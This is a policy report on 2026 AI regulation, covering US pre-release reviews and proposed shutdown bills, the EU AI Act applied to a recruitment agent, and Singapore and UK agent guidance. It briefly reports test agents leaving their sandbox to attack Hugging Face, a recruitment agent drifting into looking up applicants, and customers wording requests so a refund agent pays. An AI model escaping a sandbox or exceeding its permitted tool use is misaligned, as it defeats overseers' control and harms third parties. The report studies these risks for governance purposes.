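California's law relies on what companies report. In 2026 the federal government began to influence more directly when companies could release their models. It mostly made requests, though it used export law forcefully once, and it acted without a new statute from Congress. Several companies and legislators have since proposed formal limits that would bind every large developer.

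### The June order and two interrupted releases

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a group led by the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was assigned to work out the details. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that classified tests of hacking ability determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before any trusted partner receives the model, and may choose those partners together with the government.

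An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing in May because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

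Ten days after the signing, the government went much further when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from 12 June to 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. An online service cannot easily check each user's nationality, which probably explains why Americans lost access too. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the controls.

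Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

While the government was deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters in the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials can use early access to learn what a model can do, but not what its agents have been doing in the developer's tests.

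### A licence without published criteria

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. The government sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and decides when the public may have it. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose two models has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. OpenAI confirmed that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Given the timing, it is reasonable to infer that it did so out of fear.

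Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licence by executive order alone. He would have needed a new law or an existing power, and the order cites no such power. Export controls are an existing power, but Transformer objects that they were meant for a different purpose and that the government used them after customers already had the model. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting for safety reasons or punishing a company it disliked.

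Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the requirements and appeal against a refusal, but the June order makes both harder for AI developers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini found no defined standard in the order for designating a model and no deadline for the government's response. Developers receive their test results only "as appropriate", and because the record is classified, they have little to base a challenge on. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

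The White House has denied that it oversees models at all, on the grounds that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since companies could train their models to pass published ones and attackers could learn from them. But it could announce the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and where a company can appeal, without revealing the test questions.

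Access to unreleased models did not previously require this much secrecy. Lawfare notes that a Commerce Department centre and its predecessor have evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 under publicly announced agreements. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with public disclosure and judicial review.

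### Pausing alone and pausing together

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

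An example with invented numbers shows why such promises may not hold. Companies A and B each find a safety problem in their newest model. Each can pause for three months to fix it or carry on. They are competing for $20 billion in profit, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one pauses, it gets $4 billion and the other gets $16 billion. But each company that carries on also costs each of them an average of $3 billion, because an accident at either one would damage the whole industry.

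| Profit in billions of dollars | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 10, B 10 | A 1, B 13 |
| **A carries on** | A 13, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns $3 billion more by carrying on than by pausing, whatever B does. It earns $13 billion instead of $10 billion if B pauses, and $4 billion instead of $1 billion if B carries on. B faces the same choice, so both carry on and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had paused.

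Unlike a promise, a penalty can change these figures. Suppose the law requires both companies to pause and fines any company caught continuing $5 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected fine is $2.5 billion, and breaking the rule is still profitable. If they catch 80%, it rises to $4 billion, and each company does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

This is why inspectors need good access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He described this as the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

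Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, as The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the example, such a commitment restricts A to the top row, where B earns most by carrying on and A gets 1. That makes Anthropic's decision understandable, but a company with no prior commitment has to decide whether to pause when the commercial pressure is greatest, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

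The result also depends on how much the companies fear an accident. If carrying on cost each of them $7 billion instead of $3 billion, A would do better to pause whatever B did. Amodei similarly writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Short pauses may also cost less than the example assumes. OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. In November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

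### Who could stop what

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The three proposals differ most in how early the government could step in.

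| | What triggers action | Who evaluates | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal nobody intended | The Department of Homeland Security, with powers to inspect and subpoena | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government, if it can first convince a court |
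| Amodei's November plan | The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model; an unacceptable risk justifies a block | The company, official or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government, under a defined procedure |

A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, quoted by Rep. Lieu's office, says no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. The bill would require companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems to be able to shut them down and to report incidents within 15 days. Unlike California's law, the bill would count a loss of control as an incident even if no one is hurt.

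But the definition excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply to the July intrusion. The government could have replied that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the test, but the dispute might not have been settled before the intrusion ended. The text is dated 13 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind. They could fix the problem by limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

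The bill is clearer about appeals than the June order. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Over a 90-day pause, the maximum fine for defying an order would total $1.8 billion, less than the $3 billion that each company in the example gains by continuing. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order. A fine linked to revenue would deter the largest companies more. Anthropic proposed one in June, with higher penalties for repeat violations, according to Quartz (2026).

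Anthropic's leaked bill sets a much higher standard for government action, requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found good reason to stop the ExploitGym run, but hardly proof of that kind. By the time the government had such proof, it might have been too late to go to court. The requirement would protect companies against arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June, but a court could provide much of that protection by reviewing an order soon after it takes effect, as the Kill Switch Act would allow.

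Amodei's plan would let the government act earliest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main provisions. Companies would assess a new frontier model for alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. A check at release would have come too late for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release.

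The plan would also bar any model significantly more capable than its predecessors from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human understanding or intervention. The wait would give people time to find a model's faults before it could pass them on to later models.

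OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all developers would share. When OpenAI judged in August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, a competitor with an equally capable model but a looser definition of Critical could have continued without added precautions. With a common threshold and a common test, both would have to take precautions at the same point. An independent party would still have to run the test, since a company that tests its own model can keep the score below the threshold by choosing easier questions.

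Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create licensed organisations to verify developers' safety. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors from both parties on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of the proposals has become law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, may pass a bill but could face resistance from the White House.

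### Capture, delay and resilience

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. A company can slow down on its own without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown, but competition law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

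Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks has also called the November plan "regulatory capture". He means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by imposing costs that only large companies can afford. The suspicion also exists outside the political right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

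The charge fits some provisions better than others. A waiting period would mainly hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so it is a poor way to protect them from competition. The leaked bill is more suspect because it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with a new law should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The next version of Anthropic's bill will show whether the company adopts these positions.

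Safety advocates made the opposite complaint, calling the leaked bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators in the November plan but thinks it would delay AI progress too little. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. These are median results from a model with a wide range of outcomes, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact figures.

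Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long the safety work will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, in which case the United States might slow down on its own without losing its lead. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than that lead would last, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

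A domestic rule also leaves out some developers. The administration's framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some of the most advanced open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to volunteer for American tests. In the example, a third company outside the rule could win customers from A and B while they paused.

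This gap strengthens the case for resilience that Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to improve quickly but argue that people and organisations will largely determine how fast it changes society. They therefore urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can restore its records after an attack is safer whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model.

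Resilience could have made the attack easier to contain, though it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their sandbox. If commercial model providers had verified Hugging Face's security staff in advance and lifted the filters that blocked their analysis, the staff could have started that analysis immediately.

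## The EU AI Act applied to an agent built from several suppliers' parts

The American proposals deal mainly with a few frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also covers companies that build products on someone else's model and companies that only use those products. Their duties depend mostly on what the system is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act has no legal category for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as a high-risk AI system, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes has to meet little more than disclosure rules.

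### Three companies behind one agent

Suppose a logistics company in Lyon wants an agent to handle applications for warehouse jobs. It licenses agent software from a vendor, and the software runs on a language model that a third company trained. The employer connects the agent to its own calendar, email account and personnel database. The agent reads CVs, ranks the applicants, books interviews and sends rejections.

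In the Act's terms, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The vendor is the provider of the high-risk system and has most of the duties. The employer is the deployer. Reed and colleagues call the vendor the deployer and the employer the user, so a lawyer and an engineer who discuss "the deployer" may mean different companies.

The companies also answer to different authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model company, while a national authority supervises the vendor and the employer. If the model company sold the agent itself, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent. A national authority that suspected the model company of a breach would then have to ask the AI Office to act, and could wait up to four months to hear whether it would. In the meantime, the national authority could still act against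 the employer.

### How the employer becomes a provider

An employer takes over the vendor's duties as provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk agent, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. A recruiter who asks the company's general office assistant to rank CVs may therefore make the company a provider without the legal department knowing.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies the help that a new provider can expect. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful vendor of office assistants will include that prohibition in its standard terms. The employer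 would then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model is much harder. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a company becomes the provider only if it fine-tunes the model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning on ten years of the employer's hiring decisions would need only a tiny fraction of that. Such fine-tuning might still be a substantial modification of the recruitment system, since the agent could learn the company's past prejudices.

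The employer's choice of tools creates another difficulty. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service used in it, except for free, open-source tools. As long as the vendor is the provider, it would need an agreement with the supplier of the employer's calendar software, a company it may never have heard of.

### What the duties require inside the companies

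Before selling the recruitment agent, the vendor must assess whether the agent complies with the Act. The vendor does this itself, because among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Similarly, OpenAI's executives accept their own company's safety cases.

The vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks to applicants' fundamental rights. Its engineers have to list everything the agent can do, every system it connects to and everyone it may affect. Nannini and colleagues consider this inventory the provider's most basic task. If the inventory shows that the agent needs to read the personnel database but not change it, the engineers should remove write access from the database connection itself, because telling the model not to make changes is not a reliable barrier. Managers have to decide how much remaining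 risk is acceptable, for example how much less accurate the ranking may be for applicants who write imperfect French.

Testing for ethnic bias may require data that privacy law normally protects. The Omnibus lets vendors and employers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards.

The technical documentation describes the agent's purpose, design, data, performance and oversight. Engineers must keep it up to date with the software. Managers must decide which uses and tools the vendor will support, a commercial decision that also determines what the vendor has to test. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that documentation is often incomplete or obsolete even for ordinary software. Reed and colleagues add that a regulator can easily check whether a document exists without learning whether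 it made the system safer.

The vendor's engineers must build the system to record events, and the employer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A useful log shows which tool the agent called, what data it read and whether a person or the agent started the action. In Lyon, the model company, the vendor and the employer may each hold part of this record. They need to decide in advance who may see which part, because the logs contain applicants' personal details. Otherwise, when a rejected applicant complains, only the vendor may be able to explain the ranking.

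Human oversight also involves both companies. The vendor must design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it, and the employer must assign competent staff to do so. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, these staff need the practical power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. They also need time, since a recruiter with four hours to check 1,200 rankings would have only 12 seconds for each applicant. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that a person in this position can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

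The employer therefore has to decide how many hours to pay for and which actions must wait for approval. A rejection is hard to take back, so the engineers could hold each one for a recruiter while the agent keeps booking interviews that do not depend on that decision.

After the sale, the vendor must monitor how the agent performs. Its engineers need a baseline for comparison, such as regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules. Managers must decide how large a change requires a new assessment. The employer must also monitor the agent, and suspend it if there is reason to think it may pose a risk. Reed and colleagues interpret this duty as absolute, unlike most of the employer's other duties, which require only proper care. The employer should decide beforehand who can order a suspension during the busiest week of hiring.

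The vendor must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them, and the employer must tell the vendor about any it discovers. A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, so systematic discrimination by the agent could qualify. The engineers have to be able to trace the cause, and someone has to decide when a series of complaints amounts to an incident. A vendor with fifty customers is the most likely to notice a pattern, if the customers pass their complaints on.

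### When the agent gains a new tool

Six months later, the recruitment manager connects a service that searches applicants' social media. The vendor never tested the agent with it.

| Duty | What the new tool changes |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Posts may reveal an applicant's religion, illness or pregnancy |
| Documentation | The vendor's file describes an agent without this tool |
| Logging | The record must show which posts the agent read |
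| Human oversight | The recruiter must be able to see how a post affected the ranking |
| Monitoring | The old baseline no longer describes the agent |
| Incident reports | The cause may lie with a supplier unknown to the vendor |

A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the agent's intended purpose. The social media search probably meets this test because it introduces a new risk of discrimination. The employer would then become the provider and have to assess the agent again before using it. If the employer instead connected a second calendar that the vendor had already tested and documented, the vendor would remain the provider.

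The legal position is least clear when the agent starts using its tools for new purposes on its own. Suppose it has a web browser for checking the addresses of training colleges and begins to look up applicants with it. The employer has not modified anything, and the product did not change at any single moment. European product law assumes distinct changes, such as software updates, and Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest tension in the current rules. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. The vendor seems the right party to hold responsible here, since it supplied the browser and must consider foreseeable misuse.

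The vendor could limit the agent to a list of tested tools, and the employer could make one person responsible for approving any addition. This would have stopped the recruitment manager from adding a tool without approval. It would do little to limit the browser, because that single approved tool can reach most of the web. The vendor would also need to restrict the sites the browser can open.

### What applies now and what has to wait

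The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for recruitment systems were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including emotion recognition at work |
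| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models; older models have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; older systems must also mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
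| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes the two bans of December 2026 as additions to the original list. The older ban on emotion recognition probably already prohibits the employer from adding a tool that reads emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews. The duties to monitor systems after release and report incidents are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The rules defining those systems don't take effect until the later dates, so in practice the monitoring and reporting duties are probably delayed too.

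Until then, the employer must still comply with data protection law, which restricts decisions made entirely by machine. Spain's data protection authority confirmed in February 2026 that an organisation remains responsible for the personal data its agent handles, however autonomously the agent works.

An exemption for older systems gives the vendor a reason to start selling the agent before December 2027. If the vendor lawfully sells even one copy before then, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption may not last long if the software changes every few weeks, or if the vendor has to switch models when the model company retires an old one. While the exemption lasts, the vendor may hesitate to make a major safety improvement that would end it.

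### The rules for the underlying model

The model company must document how it trained and tested the model, and give companies such as the vendor the information they need to build on it. It also needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. For such a model, the company must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and may consider their autonomy and use of tools.

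The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out more concrete measures for meeting these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers those with systemic risk. The code is voluntary, though most large providers have signed it, and a company can use it to show how it complies. But the European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", without the presumption of compliance that official technical standards provide.

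Reed and colleagues note that a model company must document known biases in its training data but does not have to predict how a particular customer's use will change the risk. The vendor can start from the model company's documents, but it has to run its own tests on the finished agent to find out how the agent will treat warehouse applicants in Lyon.

### Models that never leave their developer

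According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market and companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service. A company also puts a system into service when it uses one it built itself. If the model company built an agent to screen applicants for its Paris office, it would be both provider and deployer, even if it never sold the agent.

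The Act is harder to apply to a model that only its developer uses, because the developer has not placed it on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. Its recitals, which guide interpretation, exclude models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to providing a product to others or affect people's rights. A regulator might argue that helping to build the company's next commercial model is essential in this sense, but the text does not settle this.

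The Act probably would not have covered the research model behind most of the July intrusion, because OpenAI was using it in a test and never meant to release it. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider of a model with systemic risk on the EU market has a continuing duty to report serious incidents, so there is a case for applying that duty to Sol's part in the attack, though Sol ran only a small share of the attacking agents. California's law is less detailed than the EU's, but it does require large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state.

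### How far the law reaches into an agent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares how far six sets of rules reach into an AI system: the EU Act, the rules of China, India and the United States, and two voluntary standards. The textbook divides the system into eight layers. Source data, retrieval, the model and its output are the "classical" ones, while memory, the agent, its actions and feedback are "agentic". Each set of rules gets a score from 0 to 3 on each layer:

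- 0: no provision reaches the layer.
- 1: the rules reach it only indirectly or through voluntary guidance.
- 2: a general duty reaches it.
- 3: a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

The average score is 1.9 for the classical layers and 1.0 for the agentic ones. The agent layer, which covers the authority that people and systems delegate to an agent, averages 0.3. The EU AI Act scores 3 for source data and for the model but 0 for the agent. The book argues that when an agent links several providers' systems through tools the deployer chose, the chain as a whole has no provider under the Act and nobody has to assess the combination.

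The authors call the scores their own reading, "not a measurement", and some of them are debatable. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 gets 1 on the agent layer because it lists the degree of autonomy as a risk factor. But the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, so by the same reasoning the Act should also get at least 1. This would raise the average for the agent layer from 0.3 to 0.5. Averaging also treats the step from no rule to voluntary guidance as equal to the step from a general duty to a specific one, and a high score does not show that anyone enforces the rule.

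The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. Without the two voluntary standards, the averages for the classical and agentic layers are 1.8 and 0.8, a slightly wider gap.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which grew out of a workshop of thirty experts in March 2026, puts less emphasis on gaps in the law. It argues that existing duties could work if companies established who controls each decision, who holds the evidence and when responsibility passes from one company to another. They would also have to agree on who may withdraw approval and how oversight changes when an agent gains a tool.

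Existing law can be effective without mentioning agents. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence and held the tax authority responsible for using the system. An employer in Lyon that blamed its agent would be unlikely to succeed with the same defence.

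But holding someone responsible after the event does not ensure that anyone tests the combination beforehand. Contracts can assign the testing when the companies know about one another, but in the example the vendor and the suppliers of the employer's tools may not. The EU could require anyone who connects an untested tool to check the whole agent with it and inform the vendor before using the tool. Under the present Act, the employer must reassess the agent only if adding the tool counts as a substantial modification, and the employer is the first to judge whether it does.

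## Guidance under existing law in Singapore and the United Kingdom

The European Union wrote binding duties for AI systems, while Singapore and the United Kingdom rely mainly on existing laws and publish guidance on using agents under them. Singapore has produced a practical guide for organisations that deploy agents. In the UK, four regulators have explained how their separate rules apply to agents that shop, book and pay on a consumer's behalf.

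### Singapore's framework and a refund agent

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Under the European rules, by contrast, the vendor of a high-risk agent has most of the duties. Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

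Suppose an online shop in Singapore sells kitchen appliances and wants an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. The agent can read orders and warehouse records and send money through the shop's payment service. The table applies the framework's four areas to this agent.

| Area | Engineer's task | Manager's decision | Record a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting risk in advance | Cap refunds in the payment service; allow them only to the card that paid | Which complaints the agent may settle, and up to what amount | The risk assessment and a dated list of the agent's permissions |
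| Human accountability | Hold large refunds until an employee approves them | Who may approve refunds, and who may suspend the agent | Each approval, with the name, the time and the evidence on screen |
| Technical controls | Test every new version; block all services except approved ones | Which error rates are acceptable | Test results, including those of rejected versions |
| End-user responsibility | Build a notice and a way to reach a person | What to tell customers and how to train staff | Old versions of the notice, training records and complaints |

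### Limits and approvals

The ministry recommends choosing suitable tasks for an agent and limiting its autonomy and its access to tools and data. A cap of 100 Singapore dollars per refund is one such limit, but it does not cap the total refunded. If customers discover wording that reliably gets the agent to pay, and 2,000 of them use it overnight, the shop could lose 200,000 Singapore dollars.

A second cap, on the daily total, would prevent this. If the agent normally pays 60 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, or $2,400 in all, a daily cap of $5,000 leaves room for a busy day and limits the worst night's loss to that amount. The engineer should set both caps in the payment service, where the agent cannot change them. The manager should choose the amounts, weighing the possible loss against the annoyance of customers whose refunds are late.

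Refunds above $100 go to an employee, in line with the framework's advice to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. The ministry warns that reviewers at such checkpoints can develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has been reliable. Suppose an employee reviews 50 refunds a day and the agent is right about 49 of them. She could approve all 50 without looking and be right 98% of the time, and she would see nothing in her daily work to show that the check had stopped working.

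The shop can find out by mixing in invented claims that she should reject. If she approves 12 out of 20, the checkpoint is missing 60% of these faults. Showing her the order and the warehouse record before the agent's recommendation may help her form her own opinion first. She also needs enough time. At three minutes each, 50 refunds take two and a half hours. If a cautious manager lowered the threshold so that 200 refunds a day needed approval, they would take ten hours, and she would have to rush and might miss more faults.

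IMDA updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update added best practices and case studies on automation bias, multi-agent systems, and agents bought from other companies. IMDA made further changes to the current version on 5 June.

If the shop buys the agent, the vendor may not share its test results or announce when it switches to another model, and either omission could invalidate the shop's own assessment. The shop should ask for the test results and notice of model changes in the contract before it connects the agent to its payment service, because it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

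### Tests and notices

The ministry wants technical controls throughout the agent's life, and gives baseline testing and access restricted to approved services as examples. The shop's engineers could test the agent on 500 old claims with known answers, 400 valid and 100 invalid. They would repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed. Suppose they compare two versions:

| | Invalid claims paid, out of 100 | Valid claims refused, out of 400 |
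|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 24 |
| Version B | 3 | 4 |

Version A makes 25 mistakes to version B's 7 and refuses six times as many customers who deserve a refund, but a manager who looks only at money lost to invalid claims will choose it. The engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they should not decide alone how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one invalid payment.

That decision can have legal consequences because some of the refused customers may be entitled to their money. If an authority investigated, the test results would prove that the shop knew about A's weakness when it chose A. Reed and colleagues warned that such evidence gives companies a reason to monitor less. But a shop with no test results would have trouble showing that it had taken any care, so an authority could reduce that incentive by treating missing records as a fault in themselves.

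The last area, end-user responsibility, fits the refund agent least well. Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that users should at least know what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Organisations should also consider training their employees to oversee agents. The shop's employees can take on some responsibility, since they can see the records and overrule the agent. A customer can check that the agent has the right order number, but cannot see why it refused a claim. The customer also did not choose to deal with an agent. For customers, the most useful part of the notice is probably how to reach a person, and the manager has to pay for enough people to answer.

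A shop that ignores the framework breaks no rule, and it may not see the value of good records until a customer sues. But a government can change voluntary guidance quickly. IMDA published its update within four months of the launch, while the EU has postponed its duties for recruitment agents until December 2027. IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents, which could help a small shop that does not know how many old claims to test or what error rate to expect.

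### Four regulators and one shopping agent

British regulators have concentrated on personal agents, which work for a consumer instead of a shop. Four of these regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), though each enforces its own laws. Suppose a woman in Leeds asks her agent to replace a broken washing machine for less than £400. The agent searches several shops, reads her emails to find her kitchen's measurements, recommends a machine and arranges to pay for it in monthly instalments.

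| Regulator | What it covers | A question about the washing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | Did the agent choose this machine because the shop pays the agent's provider? |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services, including many payment services | Did the provider need authorisation to arrange the instalments? |
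| Information Commission (ICO) | Data protection | Why did the agent read emails that had nothing to do with the kitchen? |
| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | Does searching many websites make the agent a search service with online safety duties? |

The regulators' interests overlap most when the agent buys something without asking. The CMA would want to know whether the woman understood the setting that allowed the purchase, the FCA whether she authorised the payment, and the ICO whether she knew which personal details the shop would receive. A single approval screen could address all three concerns if it showed the seller, the price, the credit terms and the personal details to be shared. A provider that designed the screen for only one regulator would probably leave something out.

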